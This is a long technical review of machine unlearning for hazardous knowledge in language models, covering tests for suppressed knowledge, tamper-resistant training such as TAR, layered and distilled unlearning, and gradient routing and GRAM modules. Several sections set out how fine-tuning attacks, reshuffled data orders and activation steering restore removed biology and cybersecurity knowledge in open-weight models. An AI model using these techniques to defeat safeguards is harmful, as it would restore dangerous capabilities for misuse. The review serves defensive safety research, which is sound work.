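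### Detecting suppressed knowledge without retraining

A test can also avoid reteaching a model by not training it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) took public models that had been trained to forget a collection of cybersecurity texts and tested them on WMDP's cybersecurity questions. They concluded that most of the forgetting methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

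*Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives some of the researchers' figures. The researchers compared the probabilities that each model gave to the full text of the four answers, instead of asking it for a letter. In 14 of the 23 unlearned models, the right answer still ranked first on most of the questions that the model had answered correctly before unlearning. In several models, restoring a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state put some suppressed answers back in first place.

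Resetting neurons requires the original model, which an outside auditor may not have. It could also restore some of the original's knowledge, although a few dozen neurons can hold little of it. *Representational Inertia* (2026) describes a test that needs only the unlearned model. The test computes the average difference between the model's activations on hazardous biology questions and on general ones, then removes that direction at a single layer.

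In an RMU model, this raised accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 31.0% to 48.9% without lowering the MMLU score. Random changes of the same size had no effect, so the model must have retained some of the knowledge. The recovery was only partial, since restoring one layer from the original model raised the score to 63%, and cybersecurity accuracy rose by only about two points.

Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, went further and tried to detect suppressed knowledge without recovering any answers. They ask a model a question about Harry Potter, then the same question with the name replaced. For question *i*,

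Δ*v*ᵢ = *h*(question) − *h*(anonymised question),

where *h* is the model's average activation at one layer. Subtracting cancels most of what the two questions share, such as their grammar, and leaves what the name contributes. The researchers expected these differences to point in similar directions when the model knows the subject and to scatter when it does not.

One of their measures divides the questions into ten batches, takes the average direction of each, and computes the mean squared distance between the directions. If all of them have length one, this equals

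*D* = 2 − 2*c*,

where *c* is their average cosine similarity. Directions with an average similarity of 0.9 give a distance of 0.2, and unrelated directions give 2. In ten models, the distance was on average 1.2 higher for TOFU's invented authors than for Harry Potter, and it was higher in every model.

This gap is large, but Harry Potter is also extremely famous, so the measure may partly reflect familiarity with his name as well as what the model can recall about him. A better comparison would use the same subject in models that had and had not learned about it. Peleg and colleagues considered it prohibitively expensive to train a model from scratch without that knowledge, and they write that there is no true oracle for what a model knows.

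They next applied five unlearning methods to three models and three subjects, attacked the resulting models in four ways, and checked whether the geometry predicted how much each attack recovered. The correlations were moderate. More scattered directions correlated with less recovery when the attacker put examples in the prompt (−0.51). But related measures of scatter correlated with more recovery under two other attacks, a search for adversarial text (0.45) and direct steering of the activations (0.48). No measure reliably predicted recovery under the fourth attack. The negative correlation is hard to interpret because examples in the prompt recovered almost nothing on average.

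An auditor who finds scattered activations therefore can't conclude that the knowledge is gone, since a model with that reading may resist one attack and be vulnerable to another. The measure looks more useful for catching a model whose answers have changed while its internal representation has not. After gradient ascent, Llama-3-8B's answers had no overlap with the correct ones, but its activations were almost as coherent as before by this measure.

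## Unlearning designed to withstand retraining

Peleg and colleagues lacked the resources to train a comparison model without any text about Harry Potter. A small image classifier takes about three hours to train on one graphics card, so image researchers can train the comparison model that most language-model experiments lack. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, used such a model to check whether unlearned models had really lost the training examples they seemed to have forgotten. They then investigated why some unlearning methods are harder to reverse than others.

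### Forgotten airplanes

The researchers trained their main classifier, ResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights, to sort the small photographs in CIFAR-10 into ten classes. They then tried to make it forget 500 of its 5,000 airplane pictures. They picked atypical airplanes, which a model tends to get wrong unless it has trained on those pictures. Ordinary airplanes would have been useless for the test, because a model recognises nearly all of them without that training.

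The never-taught model, trained from scratch without the 500 pictures, classified just under half of them correctly. Several unlearning methods lowered the original model's accuracy on them to about the same level. The researchers then fine-tuned all the models on the retained pictures alone. With some methods, accuracy on the forgotten pictures jumped to nearly 100%, while the never-taught model stayed at about 50%.

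The unlearned models' recovery must come from something that their earlier training on the 500 pictures left in their weights, since they differed from the never-taught model in having had that training. If further training on the retained pictures, which include 4,500 other airplanes, had taught the models to recognise unfamiliar airplanes, the never-taught model would have improved too, because it got the same further training.

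Other tests did not detect the difference. A simple membership-inference attack uses a model's errors to predict whether a picture was in its training data. Its accuracy was 51.6% for a model unlearned with SCRUB, one of the methods that failed, and 52.2% for the never-taught model, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The comparison was less clear on Imagenette, a collection of larger photographs. The never-taught model's score fell from 67.5% to 63.5% after fine-tuning, while the SCRUB model's rose from 85.7% to 93.4%. The experiments also concern individual pictures that a model had memorised. A never-taught model might recover some of a dangerous capability by inference, which would make the gap between it and the unlearned model harder to interpret.

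### Distance from the original weights

Siddiqui and colleagues suspected that the methods that failed had barely changed the model. They measured the straight-line distance between the weights before unlearning, θ, and after it, θ′:

*d* = √ Σᵢ (θᵢ − θ′ᵢ)².

The methods whose forgotten pictures came back after retraining had moved the weights only a short way from the original model's, while the more resistant methods had generally moved them further. The researchers also blended the original model's weights with those of other models in varying proportions. Performance broke down partway between the original model and the never-taught one, but not between the original and the SCRUB model, which suggests that SCRUB had produced a slight variation on the original. The distance the weights moved predicted resistance to retraining better than these breakdowns did. One method produced a breakdown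 while keeping the weights fairly close to the original, and it resisted retraining less well than methods that moved them further.

The simplest method they built on this finding, Weight Distortion, adds random noise to every weight and then trains the model on the retained pictures to repair it. In one set of runs, the retained-data attack raised accuracy on the forgotten pictures only from 45.8% to 58.6%. But the unlearned model classified just 86.0% of new pictures correctly, compared with about 94% for a barely altered one. In general, the methods that best resisted relearning had the lowest accuracy on new pictures.

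A large distance between a network's weights before and after unlearning can't certify that a capability is gone. If a developer reorders the neurons in a layer along with their connections, the weights change a great deal but the network computes the same function. Greater distance also only tends to go with greater resistance to retraining. One of the new methods became vulnerable again when it was used with its ResNet-18 settings on a network about twice as large.

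### Training against simulated attacks

A developer can also include resistance to retraining in the training objective. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) did this for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a method called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR).

TAR starts with ordinary unlearning, which pushes the model's activations on hazardous text towards random values. It then runs 750 rounds of simulated attack. In each round, the training program fine-tunes the model for 64 steps, mostly as an attacker would. At several points along the way, it measures how well the attack is going and calculates which change to the weights would make it go worse. It then returns to the weights from before the attack and applies that change to them. The objective is to minimise

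λ · (average over attacks of *L*ₜᵣ(attack(θ))) + *L*ᵣ(θ),

where attack(θ) is the model after a simulated attack, *L*ₜᵣ is low when the attack has failed, *L*ᵣ measures the damage to ordinary abilities, and λ sets the balance between them. Calculating exactly how a change in θ would alter the outcome of 64 training steps is too expensive. The method therefore treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights and ignores how the shift itself would change.

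The choice of *L*ₜᵣ mattered a lot. When the researchers rewarded the model for a large prediction error under attack, the error rose sharply in the attacker's first few steps and then fell, so the attack still worked. They had more success rewarding high entropy, which means spreading predictions evenly over all possible tokens. The attacker's error then stayed high throughout the simulated attack.

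The undefended model scored 70.5% on WMDP's biology questions. TAR lowered this to 28.1%, and after 26 different fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long, the score averaged 35.2%. A model unlearned with RMU went from 31.2% to 64.9% under the same attacks. With only TAR's initial unlearning step, the score rose from 27.3% to 61.6%, so nearly all of the resistance came from the simulated attacks in training. General ability again declined, with accuracy on MMLU subjects unrelated to biology falling from 67.3% to 54.7%.

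TAR's objective depends only on the model's predictions after an attack and doesn't require the weights to lose any information. A good result therefore supports the claim that the knowledge is hard to restore, but gives little evidence about whether the weights still contain it.

In one of the team's own experiments, TAR's resistance depended closely on which attacks were simulated in training. The attack fine-tuned the model on harmless text and then on hazardous text. It raised the biology score to 58.7% on a version of TAR that had not been trained against this sequence. After the researchers added a 64-step version to the simulated attacks, the full 500-step attack reached only 29.7%. They reasonably present this as evidence that developers can patch weaknesses. But developers can only patch weaknesses that someone has found, and an attacker who downloads the weights can keep looking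 for more after the developer can no longer change that copy.

### Small changes to the test

The first version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to up to 5,000 fine-tuning steps. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, re-examined TAR and RepNoise, the defence that Deeb and Roger had also broken. They used only the kinds of attack that each defence's paper claimed it could withstand, and they tested the models that its developers had released.

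In one test of RepNoise, researchers changed only the order of the attacker's training examples. They ran the same attack five times, shuffling the data with a different random seed each time. At two of the learning rates they tried, the most successful run left the model answering harmful questions nearly as readily as the undefended Llama-2-7B-Chat. TAR also failed under some seeds when they repeated attacks from the original study. The results could change just as sharply with different training software for the same attack, slightly different fine-tuning settings or a small change to the prompt format.

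An average over attack runs can hide this weakness, because an attacker needs only one working model and can discard the failures. Suppose a single run has a one-in-four chance of breaking a defence. The defence looks fairly strong on average, but an attacker who makes five independent runs has about a 76% chance (1 − 0.75⁵) of breaking it at least once.

Tamirisa and colleagues found a fault in their experiment. The data-loading library had overridden their random seeds, so the test attacks presented examples in orders already used to train TAR. After they corrected the fault, the model resisted attacks for 500 steps under several different orders, but results varied at 1,000 steps. They also found that the data meant to preserve ordinary abilities contained a good deal of hazardous material, which had left the model vulnerable to attacks through its prompts. Training again on cleaned data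 removed that weakness. The revised paper claims resistance to hundreds of attack steps.

A defence that blocks the attacks it was trained against may not block others, and in this case resistance depended partly on the order of the examples. TAR does generalise to some extent, since it was trained against 64-step attacks and withstood many 500-step ones. But it was less resistant to some unfamiliar learning rates and to methods that fine-tune only a small set of added weights. When Siddiqui and colleagues applied TAR to their unlearned image classifiers, it added no resistance.

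Qi and colleagues recommend that developers make limited claims about their models, like the ratings given to safes, and test thoroughly within those limits. A TL-15 rating certifies only that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, not that nobody will ever open it.

### Unlearning in layers

Retraining on a few of the removed facts often brings back the rest, presumably because one mechanism suppresses them all. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) tries to prevent this by building several separate mechanisms. With three groups of facts, the method first unlearns group A while preserving B and C. It then unlearns A and B while preserving C, and finally unlearns all three. Each stage is meant to add its own mechanism, so that removing one leaves the others in place.

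The paper applied this procedure to RMU, using groups of MMLU questions as the facts. The table shows accuracy on one group after an attacker retrained the model on another.

| Retrained on | Tested on | Ordinary RMU | Layered RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | A | 52% | 30% |
| C | A | 53% | 33% |
| A | B | 49% | 40% |
| C | B | 52% | 39% |
| A | C | 51% | 56% |
| B | C | 51% | 59% |

Group A, unlearned in every stage, was well protected. Group C recovered slightly more than with ordinary RMU, whichever group the attacker retrained on. This fits the design, because only the last block covers C, and retraining on any group is likely to disturb that block. A was less well protected in a version of the test that used a text corpus, where retraining on B brought A back to 54%, compared with 65% for ordinary RMU. A developer could put the most dangerous facts in the first group, but an attacker who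 already has some of those facts can retrain on them.

Layered unlearning also complicates the retraining test on split facts. Deeb and Roger predicted that their test would fail on a model that hides facts in separate places, and layered unlearning is designed to produce such a model. The low scores for group A may therefore mean only that retraining on B or C did not affect whatever was hiding the facts in A.

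### Copying the behaviour into other weights

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tried an idealised form of unlearning by training a model that had the unwanted knowledge to imitate the outputs of one that had never been exposed to it. A few steps of fine-tuning still brought the knowledge back, so a model can learn to match those outputs without losing the underlying knowledge.

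They then gave a new network random weights and trained it to imitate an unlearned model, instead of retraining the weights that had held the knowledge. Companies already use this technique, called distillation, to make smaller models from larger ones. The new network learned the wanted behaviour but not the unwanted capability. It had never stored the removed knowledge, and it could learn only what the unlearned model's outputs conveyed.

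Those outputs could still leak information. If the teacher were like the one in Hu and colleagues' postcode experiment, a student trained to match its full probabilities might learn to rank the right characters last, as the teacher does. Distilling a large model into a fresh network also takes a lot of computing. Lee and colleagues therefore propose a compromise called UNDO, which distils the unlearned model into a copy of itself whose weights they have partly replaced with noise. They report that it also makes unlearning more robust on WMDP.

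*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) similarly uses noise to delay relearning. It repeatedly blends the model's weights with random ones. If each blend is 90% old weights and 10% random ones, the original weights make up 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of the mixture after 20 rounds, ignoring any training in between. After enough rounds, the result is statistically like an untrained network. These methods fit the finding about distance in image classifiers, since noise moves the weights far from the original. More noise leaves less of the old model for an attacker to recover, but the developer then has to rebuild more of the abilities worth keeping through later training.

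### Minor components

In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (May 2026), Xiao, Xu and colleagues offered an explanation of why unlearning is so easy to reverse in language models. They recorded the activations of Llama-3.1-8B on text it was supposed to forget and used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the activations varied most. A few *dominant components* accounted for most of the variation, and many *minor components* accounted for the rest.

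Existing methods mainly changed the dominant components, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of that change. It reversed much less of the change in the minor ones. A simplified mathematical model of training predicts this pattern. It gives the share of the change that an attacker reverses along component *k* as

*R*ₖ ≈ 1 − exp(−*c* σₖ² *T*),

where σₖ² is the variance along the component, *T* is the number of retraining steps and *c* is a constant. Suppose *c*σₖ² is 0.1 for a dominant component and 0.001 for a minor one. After 50 steps, the attacker has reversed 99% of the change in the first and 5% of the change in the second.

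By the same formula, 5,000 steps would also reverse 99% of the change in the minor component, so the formula alone implies only a delay. Xiao and colleagues argue separately that more steps would not help, because the training signals along minor components differ from example to example and tend to cancel out. That argument matters more for any claim of lasting removal, but it also relies on the simplified model.

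Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), subtracts the dominant components from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss, so the loss creates little pressure to change those components. The table shows the average probability the model gave to the right answer before and after Deeb and Roger's retraining attack. MLP Breaking unlearns by making MLP outputs on the forget set differ from the original ones. CIR filters dominant components out of the weight updates, and SAM is a training technique that looks for solutions robust to small changes in the weights.

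| Method | WMDP cybersecurity | WMDP biology |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | 64.0% |
| RMU | 28.7% → 54.6% | 26.7% → 49.8% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% → 55.8% | 29.9% → 58.8% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% → 37.2% | 22.1% → 29.7% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% → 31.6% | 22.8% → 26.4% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + SAM | 26.2% → 28.5% | 25.9% → 31.4% |

The combination with MCU was a big improvement on RMU and barely affected general knowledge, with MMLU staying within a point of the original 65.1%. But CIR accounts for most of the gain. Adding MCU to plain RMU only reduced the cybersecurity score after the attack from 54.6% to 53.9%, and the combination with SAM did better on cybersecurity than the one with MCU. The test sets were also small, with about 41 cybersecurity questions and 29 biology questions (a fifth of 203 and 144), so the order of the last three rows could easily change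 with other questions.

Xiao and colleagues strengthened their evaluation by also testing an attack designed against their own defence. The attacker had the original model and trained the unlearned one to reproduce the original's activations on the known facts. The MCU version reached only 28.7% on cybersecurity and 28.0% on biology. Someone who has the original model doesn't need to attack the unlearned one, but the result is useful because it shows that even an attacker with that much information recovered little.

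These scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing, and they are among the best results any unlearning method has achieved on facts learned in pretraining. They could mean that the facts were removed, or that they were suppressed in a way this kind of retraining doesn't undo. The researchers did not test whether prompts or quantization would bring the facts back. They also left the answers to the test questions out of the retraining data, but a real attacker may have documents that contain them.

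### Following an attack from start to finish

Most of these evaluations measure a model before an attack and again at the end. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, point out that a model that holds out for 400 steps is much more resistant than one that fails at step 50, even if both end in the same state. They fine-tuned 11 open models for 500 steps and tested them every 100. At each point they calculated

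score(*t*) = safety(*t*) × capability(*t*),

where safety is the share of WMDP biology questions the model gets *wrong* and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. The overall result corresponds to the average of this score over the attack.

Suppose two models keep a capability of 0.6 throughout, and safety falls from 0.75 to 0.3 in both, so they would score the same on a test at the end. The overall result is about 0.42 if safety drops between steps 400 and 500, but about 0.21 if it drops in the first 100 steps.

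TAR came last of the 11, scoring 0.145, compared with 0.316 for an undefended Llama 3.1 8B. TAR's safety averaged 0.917 over the attack, but its capability averaged only 0.144. A safety of 0.917 means the model got about 8% of the biology questions right, when guessing would give 25%. Its general score was also below what guessing would give on mostly four-option questions. Most likely, the model had largely stopped giving usable answers to anything.

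Tamirisa and colleagues noticed that general ability was low whenever TAR withstood an attack. They considered this acceptable because an attacker gains nothing from a broken model. That is reasonable as a position on misuse, and *TamperTest* arguably penalises TAR for doing what its designers intended. But the collapse in general ability makes the low WMDP score almost useless as evidence of what the weights still hold, and the same was true of the models ruined by gradient ascent.

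*TamperTest* is also a fairly coarse measure. It asked only 100 questions per benchmark. Changing the number of examples per training step moved one model's result by 0.022, so it can't distinguish the undefended Llama from a version with a defence called latent adversarial training, which scored 0.321. Phi-3-Mini, a small model with no special defence, had the top score, 0.358. The score multiplies safety by capability, so a model can also score higher because it never learned much biology.

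### What a higher cost is worth

Developers of these defences reply that protection can be useful even if it doesn't delete the capability. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can eventually get around tamper resistance, and describe it as a supplement to other measures that increases the initial effort an attack requires. Qi and colleagues agree that such defences may make attacks harder in some cases, but note that making attacks harder on average need not improve security in the worst case.

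Unlearning that withstands retraining is most clearly useful when the people fine-tuning the model aren't trying to restore the dangerous capability. Doshi and Stickland undid ordinary unlearning by training on web pages, so any customer might undo it by accident. When Tamirisa's team fine-tuned a TAR model on economics texts, its accuracy in economics rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, but its hazardous biology score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. Unlearning that withstands a few hundred training steps could also help a company that keeps its weights private and lets customers fine-tune the model on its servers, since the company can limit the number of steps.

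An attacker who has the weights faces no such limit, and the extra training needed is small in absolute terms. Each 500-step attack in *TamperTest* used about eight million tokens (500 steps of eight passages, each up to 2,048 tokens long). Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion, so the attack used less than a millionth as much text as the original training. Papers on new defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred at most, a gap cited in *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit that runs nine attacks on 21 open models.

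Breaking a defence also takes skill, because an attacker may have to try many settings before one works. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, argues that attackers will need less skill once they have an AI model that can do the engineering. It credits the largest advance in tamper resistance to leaving dangerous material out of the training data from the start. Only one person may need to break the defence, because whoever first restores the capability in an open-weight model can publish the restored weights for others to download.

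## Knowledge trained into weights that can be deleted

Pruning and unlearning start from a finished model, in which training has spread the dangerous knowledge through weights that the model also uses for other tasks. Before training, a developer can instead set some weights aside for one subject, train the model so that it learns the subject there, and delete those weights at the end. This gives stronger evidence that the knowledge is gone than deleting weights from a finished model does, because the developer can point to how the rest of the model was trained as well as to its test scores.

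### Gradient routing

In ordinary training, a passage about viruses can change any weight in the model. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced a way to limit which weights it changes. Training works backwards from the prediction error, passing a signal from each component to the ones before it. Gradient routing multiplies this signal by a number that depends on the text:

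*g*(*v*) = Σᵤ α(*v*, *u*) · *g*(*u*) · ∂*u*/∂*v*,

where *g*(*v*) is the signal reaching component *v*, and the sum runs over the components *u* that use its output. If every α is 1, this is ordinary training. An α of 0 blocks the signal, so the weights behind it don't learn from that text through that path. The forward pass is unchanged, so the model still uses all its weights to make the prediction.

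Cloud and colleagues first trained a small network to compress pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and reconstruct them. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to the first 16 numbers and 5 to 9 to the other 16. A separate decoder that received only the second half could reconstruct 5 to 9, but it produced almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. Ordinary training does not produce this separation. Even when they trained an ordinary network on only one group of digits, its 32 numbers held enough information to reconstruct the other group.

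The early results on language models were less clear. In a model with 0.7 billion weights, the researchers routed 20 tokens, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the prediction error by 1.69 on hazardous biology text and by 1.94 on ordinary educational text, so the deletion damaged general ability more than biology. The researchers then repaired the model with 32 steps of training on ordinary text and retrained it on two biology passages. Afterward, the error was still 0.18 above its original level on biology but only 0.03 above it on ordinary text. Some of the loss was therefore specific to biology, though retraining on two passages is a very weak attack.

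They also trained a model with 28 million weights on children's stories and tried to remove stories about forests and trees. When every such story was labelled, a model that had never been trained on them was the hardest to retrain. The routed model did no better than RMU once the researchers accounted for the general damage to the routed model.

### Selective gradient masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) uses selective gradient masking, which calculates every gradient as usual, then sets some of them to zero just before the weights change. The earlier method from Cloud and colleagues blocked gradients on their way back through the network, which also distorts what weights in earlier layers learn. That method also let the target text change some weights that the developer would keep.

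The developer first reserves a small part of each layer for the target subject. In the main experiment, this was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons. Labels then divide the training text into three groups:

| Training text | Reserved weights during prediction | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target subject | Active | Only the reserved weights |
| Confidently labelled as something else | Set to zero | Only the other weights |
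| Unlabelled | Active | All weights |

During training, Shilov and colleagues set the reserved weights to zero on some of the ordinary text, a step they call selective parameter masking. This trains the model to handle other subjects without those weights. After training, the developer sets them to zero permanently.

Passages labelled as the target subject never directly change the weights that remain after deletion. A trace of the subject could still reach those weights indirectly, because unlabelled text passes through the reserved weights during training and the other weights adjust to the output. Even a perfectly labelled run might not remove everything under Deeb and Roger's strict definition, which counts every trace of a fact. But the remaining weights have had far less opportunity to learn the subject than the weights of a model unlearned after training.

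### How unlabelled text is absorbed

If dangerous text reaches training without a label, nothing stops it from changing every weight. A developer who filters the data has the same problem with every document the filter misses. In a model trained with gradient routing, however, such text tends to teach mainly the reserved weights. Cloud and colleagues named this effect absorption and proposed an explanation in three steps:

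1. Labelled text teaches the reserved weights features that are useful for the whole subject.
2. Those features also help the model predict related text that has no label, which reduces its error there.
3. A smaller error leaves less for the other weights to learn, so they don't develop the same features.

In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed only the token "California" to a single number in the residual stream. After training, the tokens most closely tied to that number also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

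Shilov and colleagues measured how much escapes absorption. They trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the language to remove, and left some of the Spanish stories unlabelled. They define *leakage* as

leakage = Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need to predict Spanish equally well / unlabelled Spanish tokens in the routed model's training.

In one run, 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) had no label. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, which is about 0.7% of the unlabeled amount, so the leakage was about 0.7%. Filtering has a leakage of 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from every document the filter misses. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

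The gradients partly support the proposed mechanism. With no masks applied, Spanish text changed the reserved weights much more than English text did. But both languages changed the other weights by similar amounts, which is hard to reconcile with such low leakage. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size, but they leave the question open.

### Biology on Wikipedia

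Shilov and colleagues ran a more realistic test. They trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. They identified biology articles with Wikipedia's own classifier, and these made up 3.7% of the text. They treated a tenth of the other articles as definitely not biology and left the rest unlabelled, so that the reserved weights could absorb any biology in articles about medicine or chemistry.

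They compared the result with two filtered models. The weak filter left out biology articles, and the strict filter also left out articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. The table gives each model's compute penalty, which is how much less training an ordinary model would need to reach the same error. A penalty of 99% means an ordinary model would do as well after 1% of its training.

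| Method | Biology | Neighbouring subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The paper also reports a 6% penalty on general knowledge. The filtered models have negative penalties because they trained for the same number of steps, with the steps not used for biology going to other subjects. Masking removed slightly more biology than either filter and did less damage to neighbouring subjects than the strict filter.

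Shilov and colleagues then retrained each model on an equal mixture of biology and other articles until its error on biology matched that of an ordinary model:

| Model | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model unlearned with RMU | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

The training data contained about 137 million tokens of biology (3.7% of 3.7 billion). Restoring the RMU model therefore took about a tenth of that amount of biology text, and restoring the masked model took two-thirds. By this measure, the masked model was as hard to restore as one that had never been taught biology, a much better result than those for unlearning after training. Retraining a model this small on that much text would still probably take less than an hour on one modern data-centre graphics card.

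The masked model's general knowledge was slightly worse than that of the filtered models, so it might have relearned slowly because it was damaged. To check this, Shilov and colleagues repeated the retraining from earlier checkpoints of the filtered models, chosen to match the masked model's error on general text. The masked model took about as long to relearn as the weakly filtered one, so damage doesn't explain the result. But the masked model's biology error fell faster at first, and they infer that masking had removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

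Even before the deletion, the masked model had a compute penalty of 85% on biology, so it had never become good at the subject. The experiment therefore mainly shows that the rest of the model learned little biology, not that a developer can remove a strong ability from a capable model. In a looser version, where biology text could also change some of the shared weights, the penalty was 30% before deletion and 88% afterwards. That model started with more biology ability, but after deletion it was still better at biology than the filtered models.

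The tests also measured only prediction error. The models were too small for the WMDP questions to give meaningful scores.

### A module for each subject

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to several subjects at once. The company AE Studio, working with Anthropic, developed its method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM). GRAM is meant to let a developer give a vetted laboratory a model with virology knowledge and everyone else the same model without it.

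GRAM adds a few small MLPs to each layer, one for each restricted subject, next to a large core MLP. The layer's output is

*h*ₒᵤₜ = Σᵢ *m*ᵢ *E*ᵢ(*h*ᵢₙ),

where *E*₁ is the core, the other *E*ᵢ are the auxiliary modules, and *m*ᵢ is 1 if a module is on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on. Deleting the virology module has the same effect as fixing its *m*ᵢ at 0.

Two probabilities govern what learns from each batch of text:

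- On a virology batch, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. The module always learns from it, and the core and other shared weights learn with probability *p*ₐₛ, called the auxiliary spread.
- On an ordinary batch, the core always learns. With probability *p*꜀ᵣ, called core robustness, a randomly chosen module is also switched on and learns too.

The second probability prepares the core to work with or without a module. If it is too low, switching on a module disturbs ordinary predictions. If it is 1, some module is always on during training, and the core does badly when all modules are deleted.

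The auxiliary spread matters more for claims about removal. In the main experiments, *p*ₐₛ was 0.3 or 0.5, so the core also learned from about 30% or 50% of the restricted batches. GRAM's core therefore learns more directly from the restricted text than the remaining weights do in selective gradient masking, and the case for removal depends more on comparing the model after deletion with one that was never taught the restricted knowledge. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a short account for general readers, gives a simpler version in which only the virology module learns from virology text.

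### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues report their results as compute ratios. They first record how an ordinary model's error on a subject falls during training. Then they find the step at which the ordinary model had the same error as the model under test, and divide it by the step that matches the ordinary model's final error:

compute ratio = *L*⁻¹(error of the tested model) / *L*⁻¹(final error of the ordinary model),

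where *L*(*s*) is the ordinary model's error after *s* steps and *L*⁻¹ converts an error back into steps.

Suppose the ordinary model trains for 10,000 steps, and its error on virology text is 2.2 at step 6,000 and 2.0 at the end. If a model without its virology module has an error of 2.2, its compute ratio is 0.6, because it predicts virology text as well as the ordinary model did after 60% of its training.

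A ratio well below 1 can correspond to a small difference in error, because error falls slowly late in training. Roland and colleagues fit the ordinary model's error with the curve

*L*(*s*) = *A*(*s* + *s*₀)^(−α),

where *A*, *s*₀ and α are constants for each subject. If α were 0.1 and *s*₀ were negligible, a compute ratio of 0.61 would mean an error only about 5% higher than the ordinary model's.

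### What remains of a deleted story topic

The first GRAM experiment used two million short children's stories, sorted into 48 topics. Roland and colleagues gave four topics their own modules and trained a model with 26 million weights. They compared it with five filtered models, one trained without any of the four topics and four that each kept one of them. They also tested MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to spread its predictions evenly over all tokens when it reads the forget set. The table gives average compute ratios. For the last column, the researchers briefly retrained each model on 128 sequences from each deleted topic.

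| Method | Ordinary stories | Kept topics | Deleted topics | Deleted topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM came very close to filtering in every column, while the effect of MaxEnt almost disappeared with retraining. But the ratios for deleted topics are high in absolute terms. In one configuration, stories about a deadline scored 0.61 with GRAM and 0.65 with filtering. A score of 0.61 means that the model still predicts those stories as well as an ordinary model does after 61% of its training. It can still use English, the usual patterns of children's stories, and much of the content that deadline stories share with the other 44 topics. Removal here means that the model matches a model never taught the topic, which also predicts these stories fairly well.

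The difference is easier to see in the stories the models wrote. One prompt began with a boy called Samuel waking to a strange whirring sound. With the alien module on, GRAM wrote that he met a small, glowing alien. With the module deleted, it wrote about as fluently, but Samuel looked out of the window and saw tiny robots working in the fields.

For a dangerous subject, deletion needs to remove the knowledge an attacker would use. Error averaged over all tokens can't show whether it has, since most words in a virology paper are ordinary ones. In a few example sentences, Roland and colleagues found that the extra error was concentrated on specialised terms, such as "latency" and "viral", but they chose those sentences to illustrate the effect.

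The small-story experiments also show that removal is weaker when the core learns from restricted text. When *p*ₐₛ was 0, deleted topics scored 0.69, rising to 0.78 after retraining. When it was 1, they scored 0.89 before retraining and 0.97 after, so very little had been removed. A higher value also improved performance on kept topics and ordinary stories, which gives a developer a reason to accept weaker removal.

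### Virology and other dual-use subjects

The next experiment used subjects closer to the real concern. A model with 800 million weights was trained on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, along with about 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised or proprietary code.

On both kept and deleted subjects, GRAM again performed about as well as filtering, using one training run instead of five. Roland and colleagues also gradually increased a module's output from zero to full strength. The compute ratio on virology rose smoothly to about 0.98, while performance on ordinary text stayed the same. This is good evidence that the module supplies the virology ability the rest of the model lacks, although the rest may still contain some virology knowledge.

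A simpler method did about as well in this experiment. The researchers trained a core on filtered data, froze it, and gave each restricted subject an adapter, a small set of added weights trained on that subject and some ordinary text. Deleting the adapter restores exactly the filtered model, so a developer doesn't have to argue that nothing leaked into the core from labelled text. GRAM did better when several subjects were needed at once. Its virology performance held steady with all four modules on, whereas combining four adapters made performance worse on every subject. Because each of GRAM's four modules can be on or off, one training run gives 16 possible versions of the model.

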